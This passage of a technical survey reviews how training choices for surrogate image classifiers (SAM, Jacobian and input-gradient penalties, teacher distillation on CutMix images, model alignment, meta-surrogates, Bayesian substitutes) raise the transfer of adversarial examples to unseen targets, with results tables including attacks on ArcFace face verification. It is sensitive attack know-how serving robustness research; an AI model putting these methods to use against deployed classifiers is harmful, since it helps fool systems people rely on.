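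One possible reason for the difference is that a squared penalty weakens as the training loss approaches zero and its gradient shrinks. SAM's uphill step has length ρ however small the gradient is, so it keeps perturbing the weights until the end of training.

SAM's advantage seems to come from the direction of its gradients. Among models of one architecture, Zhang and colleagues found that SAM's gradients aligned with those of every other training method they compared more closely than the baseline's did. Smoothness doesn't explain the advantage, since SAM beat the smoother Jacobian-regularized surrogates in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons on CIFAR-10.

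The ranking reversed on ImageNette, where Jacobian regularization beat SAM in all 12 untargeted and all 12 targeted comparisons. The ImageNette surrogates were pretrained and only briefly fine-tuned, so SAM may have changed them less, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

### Hyperparameters of the target

To find a defence, Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, varied the learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size of the target rather than the surrogate, one at a time. The attack combined ten surrogates of various architectures, all with default settings, at a budget of 8/255. The table shows accuracies in percent for a single ResNet-18 target on CIFAR-10. A higher value in the last column means less transfer.

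| Target's setting | Value | Clean images | Transferred examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defaults | η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005, batch 128 | 95 | 0 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 93 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 89 | 31 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 83 | 48 |
| Weight decay | 0.01 | 79 | 11 |
| Weight decay | 0.00004 | 93 | 5 |
| Weight decay | 0.000004 | 87 | 41 |
| Weight decay | 0.000001 | 88 | 16 |
| Batch size | 512 | 94 | 2 |
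| Batch size | 2,048 | 91 | 27 |

Lowering the learning rate makes the target steadily harder to fool with transferred adversarial examples, but more than triples its errors on clean images. Lowering weight decay also helps the defender, but unevenly. Accuracy under attack is 41% at one value and 16% at a quarter of that value. Very strong weight decay also helps a little, but the model then misclassifies a fifth of clean images. On ImageNet, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under attack from 11% to 20% but lowered clean accuracy from 69% to 47%.

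Earlier work links the noise in SGD to the ratio of learning rate to batch size. By that rule, a batch size of 2,048 should act like a learning rate of about 0.006 with the default batch size. But targets trained with learning rates of 0.004 and 0.008 kept 5% and 1% accuracy under attack, while the target trained with the large batch kept 27%, so the ratio can't fully explain the result. The larger batch also means one-sixteenth as many updates per pass, so the network may have trained less.

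Targets trained with a low learning rate are not robust in general. Under Square Attack, which queries the target up to 500 times and needs no surrogate, accuracy fell from 26% at a learning rate of 0.1 to 13% at 0.0001. These targets are easier to fool directly but harder to fool with examples transferred from a default surrogate, which suggests that the surrogate's gradients align poorly with theirs. Zimmer and Karame measured this alignment with one surrogate trained at 0.1. The median cosine similarity between its gradient and the target's was about 0.25 at high target learning rates and approached zero at low ones. The targets also became less smooth as their learning rate fell.

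#### What follows for a surrogate

The cosine between two gradients stays the same when surrogate and target swap roles, so a surrogate trained with a very low learning rate should start an attack on a default target in a nearly useless direction. Its greater curvature should also make the later steps worse. Both effects favour an ordinary or high learning rate for the surrogate. However, Zimmer and Karame did not run this experiment, and transfer, unlike the cosine, is not symmetric because it also depends on the target's own vulnerability.

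The results also don't show that more regularization than usual would improve a surrogate. All ten surrogates had default settings, so a target's low learning rate might reduce transfer because it is low or because it differs from the surrogates' rate. The difference could matter, since two mixup models have much more similar gradients than a mixup model and a standard one. Attacking low-rate targets from low-rate surrogates would separate the two explanations.

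#### The proposition and its bound

Zimmer and Karame support their results with a proposition that the upper bound on the transfer probability falls as the target becomes less smooth. Their bound splits the upper bound of Yang and colleagues into one term for the surrogate and one for the target *G*. The target's term is

$$\frac{\xi_G}{L_{G,\min}-\varepsilon B_G\left(1+\sqrt{(1+\overline{S})/2}\right)-\overline\sigma_G\,\varepsilon^2}$$

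where the symbols mean the same as in the original bound, except that the subscript *G* limits them to the target, and its highest curvature $\overline\sigma_G$ replaces β. A less smooth target has a larger $\overline\sigma_G$. That makes the denominator smaller and the whole term larger, so with everything else fixed the bound rises, contrary to the proposition.

Their argument also relies on gradient similarity falling at the same time. A lower $\overline{S}$ reduces the bound, but only slightly. If $\overline{S}$ fell from 0.25 to zero, the factor in brackets would go from 1.79 to 1.71, and a target gradient 5% longer would cancel that reduction. The curvature term would then still push the bound up. The experiments don't depend on the proposition, and lower gradient similarity explains them without it.

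### Weight decay alone in a modern surrogate

Of these studies, only the one by Demontis and colleagues varied weight decay alone in a surrogate, and its networks had two hidden layers of 50 or 200 neurons each. Zimmer and Karame varied it alone in a ResNet-18, but that network was the target. Hwang and colleagues compared ResNet-50s trained with different optimizer settings, but they changed weight decay together with the learning rate and its schedule.

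A direct test would be to train one architecture at perhaps five values of λ and attack the same targets from each. In a network with batch normalization, weight decay also changes the effective learning rate, so the test would still mix the two effects. Rescaling the weights after every pass, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues did, could separate them. Repeating the attacks on targets trained with other values of λ would show whether attackers should regularize strongly or match the target's λ.

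## Combinations of training methods

Jacobian regularization and the input-gradient penalty make a surrogate much smoother, while SAM mainly brings its gradients closer to those of other models. Because these benefits only partly overlap, Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates with SAM and one of the two penalties together. SAM with Jacobian regularization transferred better than either method alone in almost all settings, but SAM with the input-gradient penalty did worse than SAM alone at the smallest budget on CIFAR-10.

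### How the pairs were chosen

Zhang and colleagues first compared the surrogates' smoothness and found that the two input penalties produced the smoothest ones. Their published code, catalogued in Ecosyste.ms' *TransferAttackSurrogates*, measures smoothness by the largest absolute value of any Hessian eigenvalue, so a loss that curves sharply downwards also counts as unsmooth.

Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between surrogates of the same architecture as a proxy for similarity to the unknown target. For each combination of training methods, they used three pairs of models with different seeds. Only SAM was more similar than the baseline to every other method. It was also the most similar to each method except adversarial training and the two input penalties, which were most similar to one another. They suggest that these three are alike because each directly limits how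 the model responds to changes in the image.

They combined a penalty with SAM because the smoothness from the penalty and the similarity from SAM looked complementary. They also based the choice partly on transfer rates against their actual targets, where no single method was best for both data sets. An attacker could use tests on their own models instead. The measurements did not determine which penalty to pair with SAM or how strong to make it, and the choice of penalty mattered a great deal.

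### Does similarity within one architecture predict similarity to the target?

The triangle inequality for angles, which Zhang and colleagues use to justify the stand-in, guarantees very little here. If the attacker's reference model is 82 degrees from the target, a surrogate is guaranteed a positive cosine with the target only if it lies within 8 degrees of the reference model, which requires a cosine of at least 0.99 between two separately trained networks.

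The inequality can't be used to rank surrogates either. Suppose surrogate A is 60 degrees from the reference model and surrogate B is 70 degrees from it. A could be anywhere from 22 to 142 degrees from the target, and B from 12 to 152 degrees. B might be a much better surrogate even though A looks better to the attacker.

A statistical assumption would support the stand-in better. Suppose that on each image all accurate models share one gradient direction *c*, and that the rest of each model's gradient is peculiar to it. Scaled to length 1, the gradient of model F is then

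$$u_F=a_F\,c+\sqrt{1-a_F^2}\;r_F$$

where $r_F$ is perpendicular to *c*. If the peculiar parts of different models are also perpendicular to each other, the similarity of F and G is simply $a_F a_G$. A surrogate with a larger $a_F$ would be more similar to every target, so the attacker could rank surrogates on any reference model.

Zhang and colleagues' measurements between ResNet18 surrogates and VGG16 targets allow a rough check of this assumption. If it holds, replacing the standard surrogate with a SAM surrogate should multiply the cosine similarity by the same factor for every target. The factor was between 1.39 and 1.44 for targets trained normally, with Cutout, with label smoothing or with weak adversarial training. The CutMix and mixup targets did not fit this pattern, with factors of 1.13 and 1.76 respectively.

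The assumption fails when two models share something that other models lack, as two models trained with mixup do. Two ResNet18s might also share a direction that comes from their architecture. A training method that strengthened this direction would improve results in the stand-in test but not transfer to a VGG16.

In the comparison within one architecture, SAM was the only method with a general advantage. Against the VGG16s, SAM again increased similarity for all six kinds of target training, but so did Jacobian regularization. The discrepancy may be because the two comparisons cover different sets of models. Including a second architecture among the reference models would be an easy precaution.

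### Training with SAM and a penalty together

The most direct way to combine the methods is to apply SAM to the penalized loss. With *R* for the penalty averaged over the training images, the objective becomes

$$\max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho}\big[L(w+v)+\lambda R(w+v)\big]$$

Combining SAM with an input-gradient penalty favours weights around which both the loss and its gradient with respect to the input pixels stay small. Since each method roughly doubles training time, the combination would take about four times as long as standard training, unless the penalty is included in only one of SAM's two gradient computations.

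Ecosyste.ms copies an example command for SAM with the input-gradient penalty that uses ρ = 0.1 and λ = 0.1. The example for Jacobian regularization alone uses λ = 0.05. In the study's main tables, the surrogates trained with a single penalty used λ = 0.5 for the input-gradient penalty and λ = 0.0001 for Jacobian regularization, so running the examples unchanged would not reproduce those surrogates.

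### The pairs beside their parts

On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of each surrogate and its transfer success rates against ResNet50 under PGD were, in percent:

| Surrogate training | Accuracy | Untargeted, 4/255 | Untargeted, 8/255 | Targeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 8/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4 | 54.3 | 79.9 | 18.3 | 39.4 | 55.7 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 92.8 | 62.3 | 96.0 | 25.7 | 70.8 | 89.9 |
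| Jacobian regularization | 94.5 | 74.2 | 94.1 | 38.6 | 75.2 | 87.3 |
| SAM | 95.2 | 76.1 | 97.5 | 35.0 | 74.7 | 92.3 |
| SAM and input-gradient penalty | 92.7 | 64.7 | 97.6 | 28.6 | 81.8 | 99.2 |
| SAM and Jacobian regularization | 95.2 | 83.1 | 98.6 | 44.2 | 85.5 | 98.3 |

On CIFAR-10, surrogates trained with both SAM and Jacobian regularization produced adversarial examples that transferred at least as well as those from either method alone in all 24 combinations of target model, perturbation budget and attack goal. The advantage over SAM alone was clearest where there was room for improvement, as in the targeted attack at 8/255, where the gain was 10.8 points. The surrogates trained with both methods were also slightly more accurate on clean images than the baseline.

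SAM with the input-gradient penalty compared better with the other surrogates at a perturbation limit of 16/255 than at 4/255. At 4/255, its success rates in untargeted attacks were 6 to 23 points below those of SAM alone and only about 2 points above those of the penalty alone. Its rate against DenseNet121 was 65.4%, below the baseline's 70.7%. At 16/255, it was among the best surrogates, and it did better than SAM with Jacobian regularization in targeted attacks on ResNet50.

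Gradient similarity explains much of this. With a standard VGG16 target, the average cosine similarity between surrogate and target gradients was 0.141 for the baseline and 0.196 for SAM. Adding Jacobian regularization to SAM raised it to 0.219, but adding the input-gradient penalty lowered it to 0.153, which removed most of SAM's advantage. A surrogate that is very smooth but little better aligned with the target than the baseline should do best at large perturbation budgets, as SAM with the input-gradient penalty did.

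The surrogate's resistance may also limit its results at small budgets. At 4/255, its untargeted rates against the four targets spanned about 7 points, whereas SAM's spanned 24. The input-gradient penalty alone had the same narrow range. A weaker penalty might therefore work better with SAM, but the main results include only one strength for each pair.

#### Whether the gains add up

Success rates can't exceed 100%, so adding percentage points understates how well two methods work together. Comparing failure rates is fairer. Against ResNet50 at 4/255, Jacobian regularization left 56% of the baseline's failures and SAM left 52%. If the methods worked independently, together they would leave about 30% of those failures, for a success rate of 86.5%. The measured rate was 83.1%, so their benefits overlap only a little. The same calculation predicts 80.3% for SAM with the input-gradient penalty,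 far above the measured 64.7%.

On ImageNette, that large shortfall disappears. The untargeted rates at 8/255, in percent with error bars over three seeds, were:

| Surrogate training | VGG16 | DenseNet121 | MobileNetV2 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.7 ± 1.1 | 42.7 ± 3.5 | 18.3 ± 0.7 | 18.5 ± 1.3 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 62.5 ± 14.3 | 85.6 ± 9.0 | 65.2 ± 16.4 | 58.4 ± 14.0 |
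| Jacobian regularization | 68.5 ± 2.1 | 87.0 ± 0.2 | 67.6 ± 3.6 | 56.0 ± 5.6 |
| SAM | 58.7 ± 2.7 | 72.8 ± 2.0 | 42.3 ± 1.1 | 34.7 ± 1.7 |
| SAM and input-gradient penalty | 72.5 ± 10.9 | 92.6 ± 2.8 | 78.5 ± 9.5 | 68.9 ± 10.3 |
| SAM and Jacobian regularization | 76.6 ± 5.6 | 93.6 ± 1.2 | 73.1 ± 7.7 | 65.9 ± 7.7 |

If the effects of the combined methods were independent, SAM with Jacobian regularization would reach 81.8% against VGG16, and SAM with the input-gradient penalty would reach 78.3%. Both pairs scored about 5 points lower. Each pair did better than the other against two of the four targets, and the error bars are too wide to tell which pair is better. SAM with the input-gradient penalty beat SAM alone against every target even at a perturbation budget of 4/255, so the pair's weakness at that budget appears only on CIFAR-10.

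The penalties contributed more than SAM on ImageNette. Adding a penalty to SAM raised the rate by 14 to 36 points, while adding SAM to a penalty raised it by 6 to 13. The second gain is less certain because some of the error bars overlap. An attacker limited to one surrogate might prefer Jacobian regularization alone, which gave more consistent results across seeds than either combination.

The combination of SAM and Jacobian regularization has a smaller lead on CIFAR-10 when the attack is AutoAttack. At 8/255 against ResNet50, the combination reached 90.4% and SAM alone reached 88.4%, with error bars of about 4 points each. On ImageNette, the combination still beat Jacobian regularization alone by 4 to 8 points, again with wide error bars.

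### Better surrogates with stronger attacks

Zhang and colleagues also attacked three CIFAR-10 surrogates with momentum, and with momentum and random resizing together. They used newly trained models with other seeds, so the PGD figures differ slightly from those above. The success rates against ResNet50, in percent, were:

| Surrogate training | Goal and budget | PGD | Momentum | Momentum and resizing |
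|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Untargeted, 4/255 | 55.9 | 58.5 | 73.6 |
| SAM | Untargeted, 4/255 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 85.2 |
| SAM and Jacobian regularization | Untargeted, 4/255 | 81.9 | 85.4 | 85.1 |
| Standard | Targeted, 8/255 | 44.1 | 44.5 | 71.1 |
| SAM | Targeted, 8/255 | 74.1 | 81.3 | 90.5 |
| SAM and Jacobian regularization | Targeted, 8/255 | 86.8 | 91.2 | 94.4 |

Plain PGD on the combined surrogate transferred better than the strongest of these attacks on the standard surrogate, against all four targets and at both budgets. Retraining the surrogate therefore helped more than improving the attack. An attacker can do both, but the gains overlap. In the untargeted attack, momentum and resizing raised the transfer rate by 17.6 points on the standard surrogate, 9.8 on the SAM surrogate and 3.2 on the combined surrogate.

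Most of that overlap comes from resizing, since momentum alone helped the SAM surrogate more than the standard one. On the combined surrogate at 4/255, adding resizing to momentum slightly lowered the untargeted success rate against three of the four targets. The drops were at most 1.1 points and have no error bars, but their direction fits the account of resizing in *The Scissors Effect*. With resizing, SAM alone did slightly better than the combined surrogate against those three targets. In targeted attacks at 8/255, where smoothness had more room to help, the combined surrogate still did better.

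### Fine-tuning into a set of models

Gubri and colleagues introduced LGV (large geometric vicinity) in 2022. The method fine-tunes a trained model at a high constant learning rate, saves the model at intervals, and attacks the whole set of saved models. The goal is a perturbation that works across many nearby solutions and depends less on any one of them.

Zhang and colleagues started from each of the same three surrogates and fine-tuned it at a learning rate of 0.05 with plain SGD, with SAM, or with SAM and Jacobian regularization. The table gives the success rates of the resulting sets against ResNet50, in percent, with the untargeted rate at 4/255 before the slash and the targeted rate at 8/255 after it:

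| Starting surrogate | No fine-tuning | Plain SGD | SAM | SAM and Jacobian regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.9 / 44.1 | 78.0 / 80.3 | 83.8 / 90.6 | 83.6 / 89.7 |
| SAM | 75.5 / 74.1 | 69.1 / 59.1 | 82.1 / 87.5 | 83.0 / 87.4 |
| SAM and Jacobian regularization | 81.9 / 86.8 | 75.7 / 75.2 | 83.2 / 88.7 | 84.9 / 90.6 |

Plain fine-tuning greatly improved the standard surrogate but lowered the success rates of the other two against every target, at 4/255 and 8/255, in both untargeted and targeted attacks. A larger set of models is therefore not always better than one good model. Without fine-tuning, the combined surrogate beat the set made from a standard model in 12 of 16 comparisons and lost the other four by less than a point.

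Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to plain SGD leaving the region of weights with better transfer that SAM finds. This fits the drop from the starting point but not the differences between rows. If plain SGD only led all three surrogates back to ordinary solutions, their final rates should be about equal, but the set that began with SAM transferred 9 points worse in untargeted attacks and 21 points worse in targeted ones than the set that began with standard training. Attacking single models saved at different stages would separate the effect of moving the weights from the effect of averaging over a set.

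When the fine-tuning used SAM, the choice of starting surrogate hardly affected the untargeted rate. The three sets had rates within 2 points of each other, although the rates of the starting surrogates had differed by 26 points. An attacker with a standard model could therefore fine-tune it with SAM and reach nearly the best rate in the table without training a surrogate from scratch.

### What benchmarks hold fixed

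Studies of attack algorithms usually fix the surrogate and vary the attack, the reverse of Zhang and colleagues' main experiment. The benchmark of Wang and colleagues uses 1,000 ImageNet-style images and, unless stated otherwise, a ResNet-50 surrogate. Its targets are much more varied and include convolutional networks, vision transformers and five defences. The benchmark does not compare combinations of attacks from different classes.

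Using the same surrogate for every attack makes the comparison fair, and Wang and colleagues found that some published methods failed to beat older baselines under equal conditions. However, each attack's gain is then measured on only one surrogate. The settings identify that surrogate by its architecture, but a ResNet-50 can be trained with different recipes, and an attack could rank differently on torchvision's older and newer weights.

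Variance tuning, one of the attacks in the benchmark, shows why smoothness could change a ranking. At each step it corrects the gradient by

$$\Delta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\nabla_{x'} L(f(x'),y)\right]-\nabla_x L(f(x),y)$$

where *x*′ is a random point near the current image *x*. In the benchmark, adding this correction to momentum raised the success rate against VGG-16 from 57.9% to 70.8% and against a vision transformer from 14.5% to 31.9%. If the surrogate's gradient hardly changes near the image, the two terms almost cancel and the attack becomes ordinary momentum. Much of the advantage could therefore vanish on a surrogate trained with Jacobian regularization, even if that surrogate gave higher success rates overall.

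Testing this would require only a few more surrogates of the same architecture, such as one with standard training, one with mixup and label smoothing, and one with SAM and Jacobian regularization. Running every attack on each surrogate would show which attacks improve transferability even with a good surrogate and which mainly compensate for a poor one. Zhang and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment, with three surrogates and three attacks, on CIFAR-10 only.

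### Untested combinations

Zhang and colleagues' main comparison includes nine training methods besides the baseline, but they tested only two of the 36 possible pairs. Among combinations of SAM and the two input penalties, they did not test the two penalties together or all three methods together. The penalties produce similar gradients, so combining them may add little, but Jacobian regularization might partly offset the input-gradient penalty's weakness at small perturbation budgets. Wu and colleagues' LRS-F also combines two penalties, both on how the loss responds to changes in the image, but it does not include SAM.

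Combinations with augmentation matter more to an attacker who relies on public models. Neither of the tested pairs shows whether SAM or Jacobian regularization could restore the transferability that mixup, CutMix and label smoothing remove. The comparison of vision transformers doesn't show this either, because none of its models combined SAM with strong augmentation.

Soft labels may combine well with SAM or Jacobian regularization. Yang, Xiao and Yu found that CutMix images improved a surrogate when a trained network supplied the labels. A surrogate trained with such labels and Jacobian regularization might benefit from both, or the benefits might overlap, as those of resizing and smoothness do. Comparing surrogates of one architecture trained with neither method, each alone, and both would be enough to find out, provided that each is trained with several seeds and attacked at both small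 and large perturbation budgets.

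## Surrogates trained or fine-tuned for transfer

SAM and most of the input penalties were designed to make classifiers more accurate or more robust, and they help attackers only as a side effect. Other methods train or adjust a surrogate specifically to improve transfer. Some make the surrogate copy the outputs of a second model, one differentiates through the attack, and one changes the surrogate's weights while the attack is running.

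### A teacher's labels on CutMix images

Yang, Xiao and Yu call their design a dark surrogate model, after "dark knowledge", an older name for the information in a trained network's predicted probabilities. The surrogate starts from random weights and learns to reproduce the probabilities of a finished classifier, the teacher. For each batch of training images, the program:

1. applies CutMix to the images;
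2. runs the result $\tilde x$ through the teacher and keeps the predicted probabilities $p_T(\tilde x)$;
3. runs $\tilde x$ through the surrogate to get $p_\theta(\tilde x)$;
4. updates the surrogate's weights θ to lower the cross-entropy between the two, $-\sum_i p_{T,i}(\tilde x)\ln p_{\theta,i}(\tilde x)$.

The loss contains neither the correct label nor the usual CutMix label. An attacker who already has a teacher could therefore use unlabelled images.

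On CIFAR-10, each teacher was a standard model with the same architecture as its surrogate. The table gives success rates in percent for a single large step at a budget of 16/255:

| Surrogate | Target | Standard training | Teacher's labels | Teacher's labels on CutMix images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | DenseNet121 | 73.0 | 74.1 | 90.7 |
| ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 | 70.0 | 68.2 | 87.8 |
| DenseNet121 | ResNet18 | 45.2 | 46.2 | 72.2 |
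| DenseNet121 | MobileNetV2 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 88.4 |
| MobileNetV2 | ResNet18 | 38.2 | 41.3 | 64.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | DenseNet121 | 60.6 | 59.7 | 85.7 |

Using the teacher's labels alone changed the rate by between −1.8 and +3.1 points, which could be chance with 1,000 test images. A network trained on CIFAR-10 gives the correct class a probability close to 1 for nearly every training image, so its labels hardly differ from ordinary ones. CutMix produces images for which the teacher spreads its probability over several classes, and these probabilities carry information about what each image contains. Using the teacher's labels and CutMix together raised the rate by 17.7 to 27.0 points.

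The source of the labels matters because an attack follows the gradients of the surrogate's outputs. A surrogate that matches a teacher on many cut and pasted images has to copy how the teacher's probabilities change as parts of objects appear and disappear. The standard CutMix label weights the two images' classes only by the patch's area, so fitting it doesn't teach the surrogate how to respond to those changes.

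This explains why the surrogate's gradient should resemble the teacher's, but not why the surrogate transfers better than the teacher. A perfect copy would transfer as well as the original, so the gain must come from what the surrogate fails to copy. Perhaps the surrogate learns the broad patterns in the teacher's outputs more easily than the teacher's quirks, and other models share mainly the broad patterns. Yang, Xiao and Yu measured neither gradient similarity nor smoothness, so this is a guess.

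#### Mixing ordinary labels back in

An earlier distillation method combined the teacher's probabilities with the ordinary label *y*:

$$\tilde y=\beta\,p_T(x)+(1-\beta)\,y$$

Yang, Xiao and Yu varied β on ImageNet with one ResNet18 teacher and no CutMix. The average success rate over nine targets increased with β and was highest at β = 1, where training uses only the teacher's labels. Adding CutMix images raised it further. Unlike on CIFAR-10, the teacher's labels helped by themselves, presumably because a network with a thousand classes, many of them dog breeds, is less often certain. The benefit evidently comes from the information in the soft labels rather than from softness alone, since label smoothing, which gives every wrong class the same probability, lowers transfer.

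With CutMix and a ResNet18 teacher, the average success rate of an attack combining momentum, random transformations and gradient blurring rose from 74.5% to 88.8% on the three normal targets and from 53.4% to 73.0% on the six defended ones. With momentum alone, the rate against Inception-v3 rose from 62.0% to 80.9%, so the gain doesn't depend on the stronger attack.

The best teacher often had a different architecture from the surrogate. Adversarial examples from a DenseNet121 surrogate fooled Inception-v3 92.6% of the time with a DenseNet121 teacher and 97.8% with a ResNet18 teacher. For a ResNet18 surrogate, the success rate was 95.0% with a MobileNetV2 teacher, 92.4% with a ResNet18 teacher and 90.5% with a DenseNet121 teacher. DenseNet121 is usually the most accurate of these three models on ImageNet, but it was the worst teacher, or tied for worst, for every surrogate against Inception-v3.

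The teacher can itself be a surrogate improved by another method. When Yang, Xiao and Yu used a ResNet18 adversarially trained on very small perturbations as the teacher, the targeted success rate against Inception-v3 rose from 46.2% for the teacher to 63.1% for its student. They also tested face verification, in which a model decides whether two photographs show the same person. Attacks intended to make ArcFace match photographs of two different people succeeded 60.6% of the time with a standard surrogate, 69.9% with a surrogate trained on a teacher's labels, and 76.8% when the training also used CutMix.

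### Model alignment

Training a surrogate to copy another model's outputs takes much less work if the surrogate is already a trained classifier. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (Ma, Farahmand and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes a trained ImageNet classifier for one pass over the training images. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's predictions and those of a second classifier, the witness, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Like the dark surrogate's training, this fine-tuning doesn't use the correct labels.

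They stop after one pass because longer tuning could fit the surrogate to the witness's own peculiarities. The table gives success rates in percent for a ResNet50 surrogate, with 20 steps of PGD at 4/255:

| Witness | VGG19 | DenseNet121 | Inception-v3 | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 | 50.6 | 36.1 | 22.7 |
| ResNet18 | 67.9 | 78.5 | 55.2 | 32.3 |
| ResNet50, another seed | 50.1 | 59.6 | 40.8 | 25.3 |
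| ResNet101 | 47.1 | 55.0 | 39.7 | 24.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.4 | 37.8 | 27.6 | 18.5 |

A second copy of the same architecture helps, but a smaller ResNet helps far more. Ma and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to learn many model-specific features, so they rely on those other models share. They measure capacity by parameter count, but this doesn't fit all their results. DenseNet121 has about 8 million parameters and ResNet18 about 12 million, yet DenseNet121 as witness raised the rate against VGG19 by only 8.4 points, compared with 24.4 for ResNet18. ResNet18 was also the better teacher in the dark surrogate experiments. It is shallower and less accurate than DenseNet121, and either property might matter more than size.

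Aligning ResNet50 with a vision transformer made it a worse surrogate, while ViT-B/16 became a better one with either convolutional or transformer witnesses. Ma and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to architecture, since earlier work suggests that convolutional networks have more trouble imitating transformers than transformers have imitating them. The asymmetry could also come from the training recipes, because their ViTs were trained with mixup, CutMix, RandAugment and label smoothing, whereas their convolutional networks had only random resizing, crops and flips. Aligning a ResNet50 with a ViT may therefore give it some effects of a recipe that hurts transfer, and aligning a ViT with a convolutional network may partly remove those effects.

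The training recipe can't fully explain the gain, because using ViT-T/16, a small transformer with the same recipe as the surrogate, as the witness still raised the ViT-B/16 surrogate's success rate against ResNet50 from 19.7% to 29.4%. Using DenseNet121 as the witness raised it to 33.6%.

Alignment improved both properties that the theory links to transfer. After ResNet50 was aligned with ResNet18, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of its loss on clean images fell from 4.16 to 1.25, and the average cosine similarity between the two models' input gradients rose from 0.043 to 0.096. Because ResNet18 is the witness model, this rise does not directly show that ResNet50 became more similar to the target models.

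An attacker who has a witness could instead attack it together with the surrogate, but alignment worked better in a separate test. Adversarial examples from the aligned ResNet50 alone fooled VGG19 90.6% of the time and Inception-v3 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.9% and 60.1% for a joint attack on the original ResNet50 and ResNet18. Aligning with four ResNet18 witnesses instead of one raised the success rate against DenseNet121 by less than one percentage point, so one witness is nearly enough if the others are of the same kind.

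### Differentiating through the attack

Both methods so far improve transfer indirectly. Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack*, optimize it directly. Their attacker has one or more ordinary classifiers $F_1,\dots,F_N$, the source models, and trains a new network $M_\theta$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(F_i(A(M_\theta,x,y)),\,y\big)\right]$$

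where *A* is an attack on $M_\theta$ and returns the altered image. For each batch, the program attacks the new network, feeds the resulting images to the source models, and changes θ to raise the source models' losses. Nothing in the objective rewards correct classification by $M_\theta$. It only needs an input gradient that leads an attack to images that fool other models.

To update θ, the program must differentiate through the steps of the attack. PGD's sign function prevents this, because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. During training, Qin and colleagues replace the sign of the gradient *g* with

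$$\frac{g}{\sum_j|g_j|}+0.01\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{g}{\mathrm{mean}_j|g_j|}\right)+0.01\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

The arctangent is a smooth approximation of the sign function. For a CIFAR-10 pixel value whose gradient has the average size, the sign term contributes about 0.01 to the step, the arctangent term about 0.005 and the remaining term about 0.0003. The sign term therefore sets most of the step but passes back no information about θ, and nearly all of that information comes through the arctangent. Consistent with this, removing the arctangent in the ablation lowered success rates by 17.5 to 37.3 points, while removing the sign term lowered them by at most 1.8. After training, the attacker runs ordinary PGD on $M_\theta$.

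On CIFAR-10, the meta-surrogate was a 13-layer ResNet trained against eight source models. At a budget of 15/255, it fooled a MobileNetV3 91.8% of the time. PGD on all eight source models at once reached 51.8%, and adding momentum raised that to 70.2%. AEG, which trains a generator network to output perturbations, reached 90.8%. The meta-surrogate's lead over AEG ranged from 1.0 to 5.9 points across eight targets, so its advantage over other trained attackers is much smaller than over PGD. In targeted attacks, its lead over AEG was between 1.8 and 17.7 points.

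The ImageNet results depend on the source model. With Inception-v3 as the only source, the meta-surrogate fooled Inception-v4 90.9% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the best of six attacks run directly on the source. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the source, it fooled Inception-v3 only 44.7% of the time, while one of the direct attacks reached 78.2%. Qin and colleagues suspected a poor match between the architectures and replaced the meta-surrogate's ResNet with a small Inception network, which raised the rate to 64.3%, still well below the direct attack.

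### Following the data distribution

In *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue that different classifiers all tend to fail on an image that no longer resembles its class, and to accept a wrong label if the image has come to resemble that label's class. They conclude that an attacker should move the image along the gradient of $\log p(x\mid y)$, the log-density of images in class *y*.

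An ordinary surrogate supplies a different gradient. By Bayes' rule,

$$\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)=\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)+\nabla_x\log p(x)$$

A classifier estimates only the first term on the right. The second term describes how typical the image is of images in general, which a network doesn't need to learn in order to classify. Zhu and colleagues fine-tune the surrogate so that its gradient, $\nabla_x\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, approximates the whole left-hand side.

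The true density is unknown, but the standard score-matching identity gets around this. Up to a constant, the expected squared distance between the two gradients is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(\nabla_x^2L)\right]$$

where *L* is the surrogate's cross-entropy. The first term is the squared input-gradient penalty. The second has the opposite sign to a smoothness penalty, because it rewards curvature at the training images. Matching the data distribution is therefore not just another way to smooth the loss, although the first term should still have some of that effect.

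Zhu and colleagues report that the method improves the targeted success rate by up to 40%. At a budget of 32/255, chosen to make the changes visible, a targeted attack on a photograph of a tree frog produced recognizable features of corn. An out-of-distribution detector also separated their untargeted examples from clean images better than it separated ordinary PGD examples. These results fit their explanation, but networks trained with an input-gradient penalty also produced more plausible wrong digits, so the results don't isolate the effect of the density term.

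### Bayesian substitute models

The attacker doesn't know the target's weights, which differ from the surrogate's. *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) represents this uncertainty with a normal distribution over the surrogate's weights. At each step, the attack draws several sets of weights from this distribution and follows the gradient of their average loss. Because it can draw new sets at every step, the attack behaves as if it had an unlimited supply of surrogates.

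The attacker can place the distribution around a finished network's weights without any training. Random changes to the weights damage the network, however, so Li and colleagues first fine-tune it for ten passes to keep the loss low under the worst likely change. To first order, the worst change of length λ points along the weight gradient, and the training loss becomes

$$L(w)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_w L(w)\|_2$$

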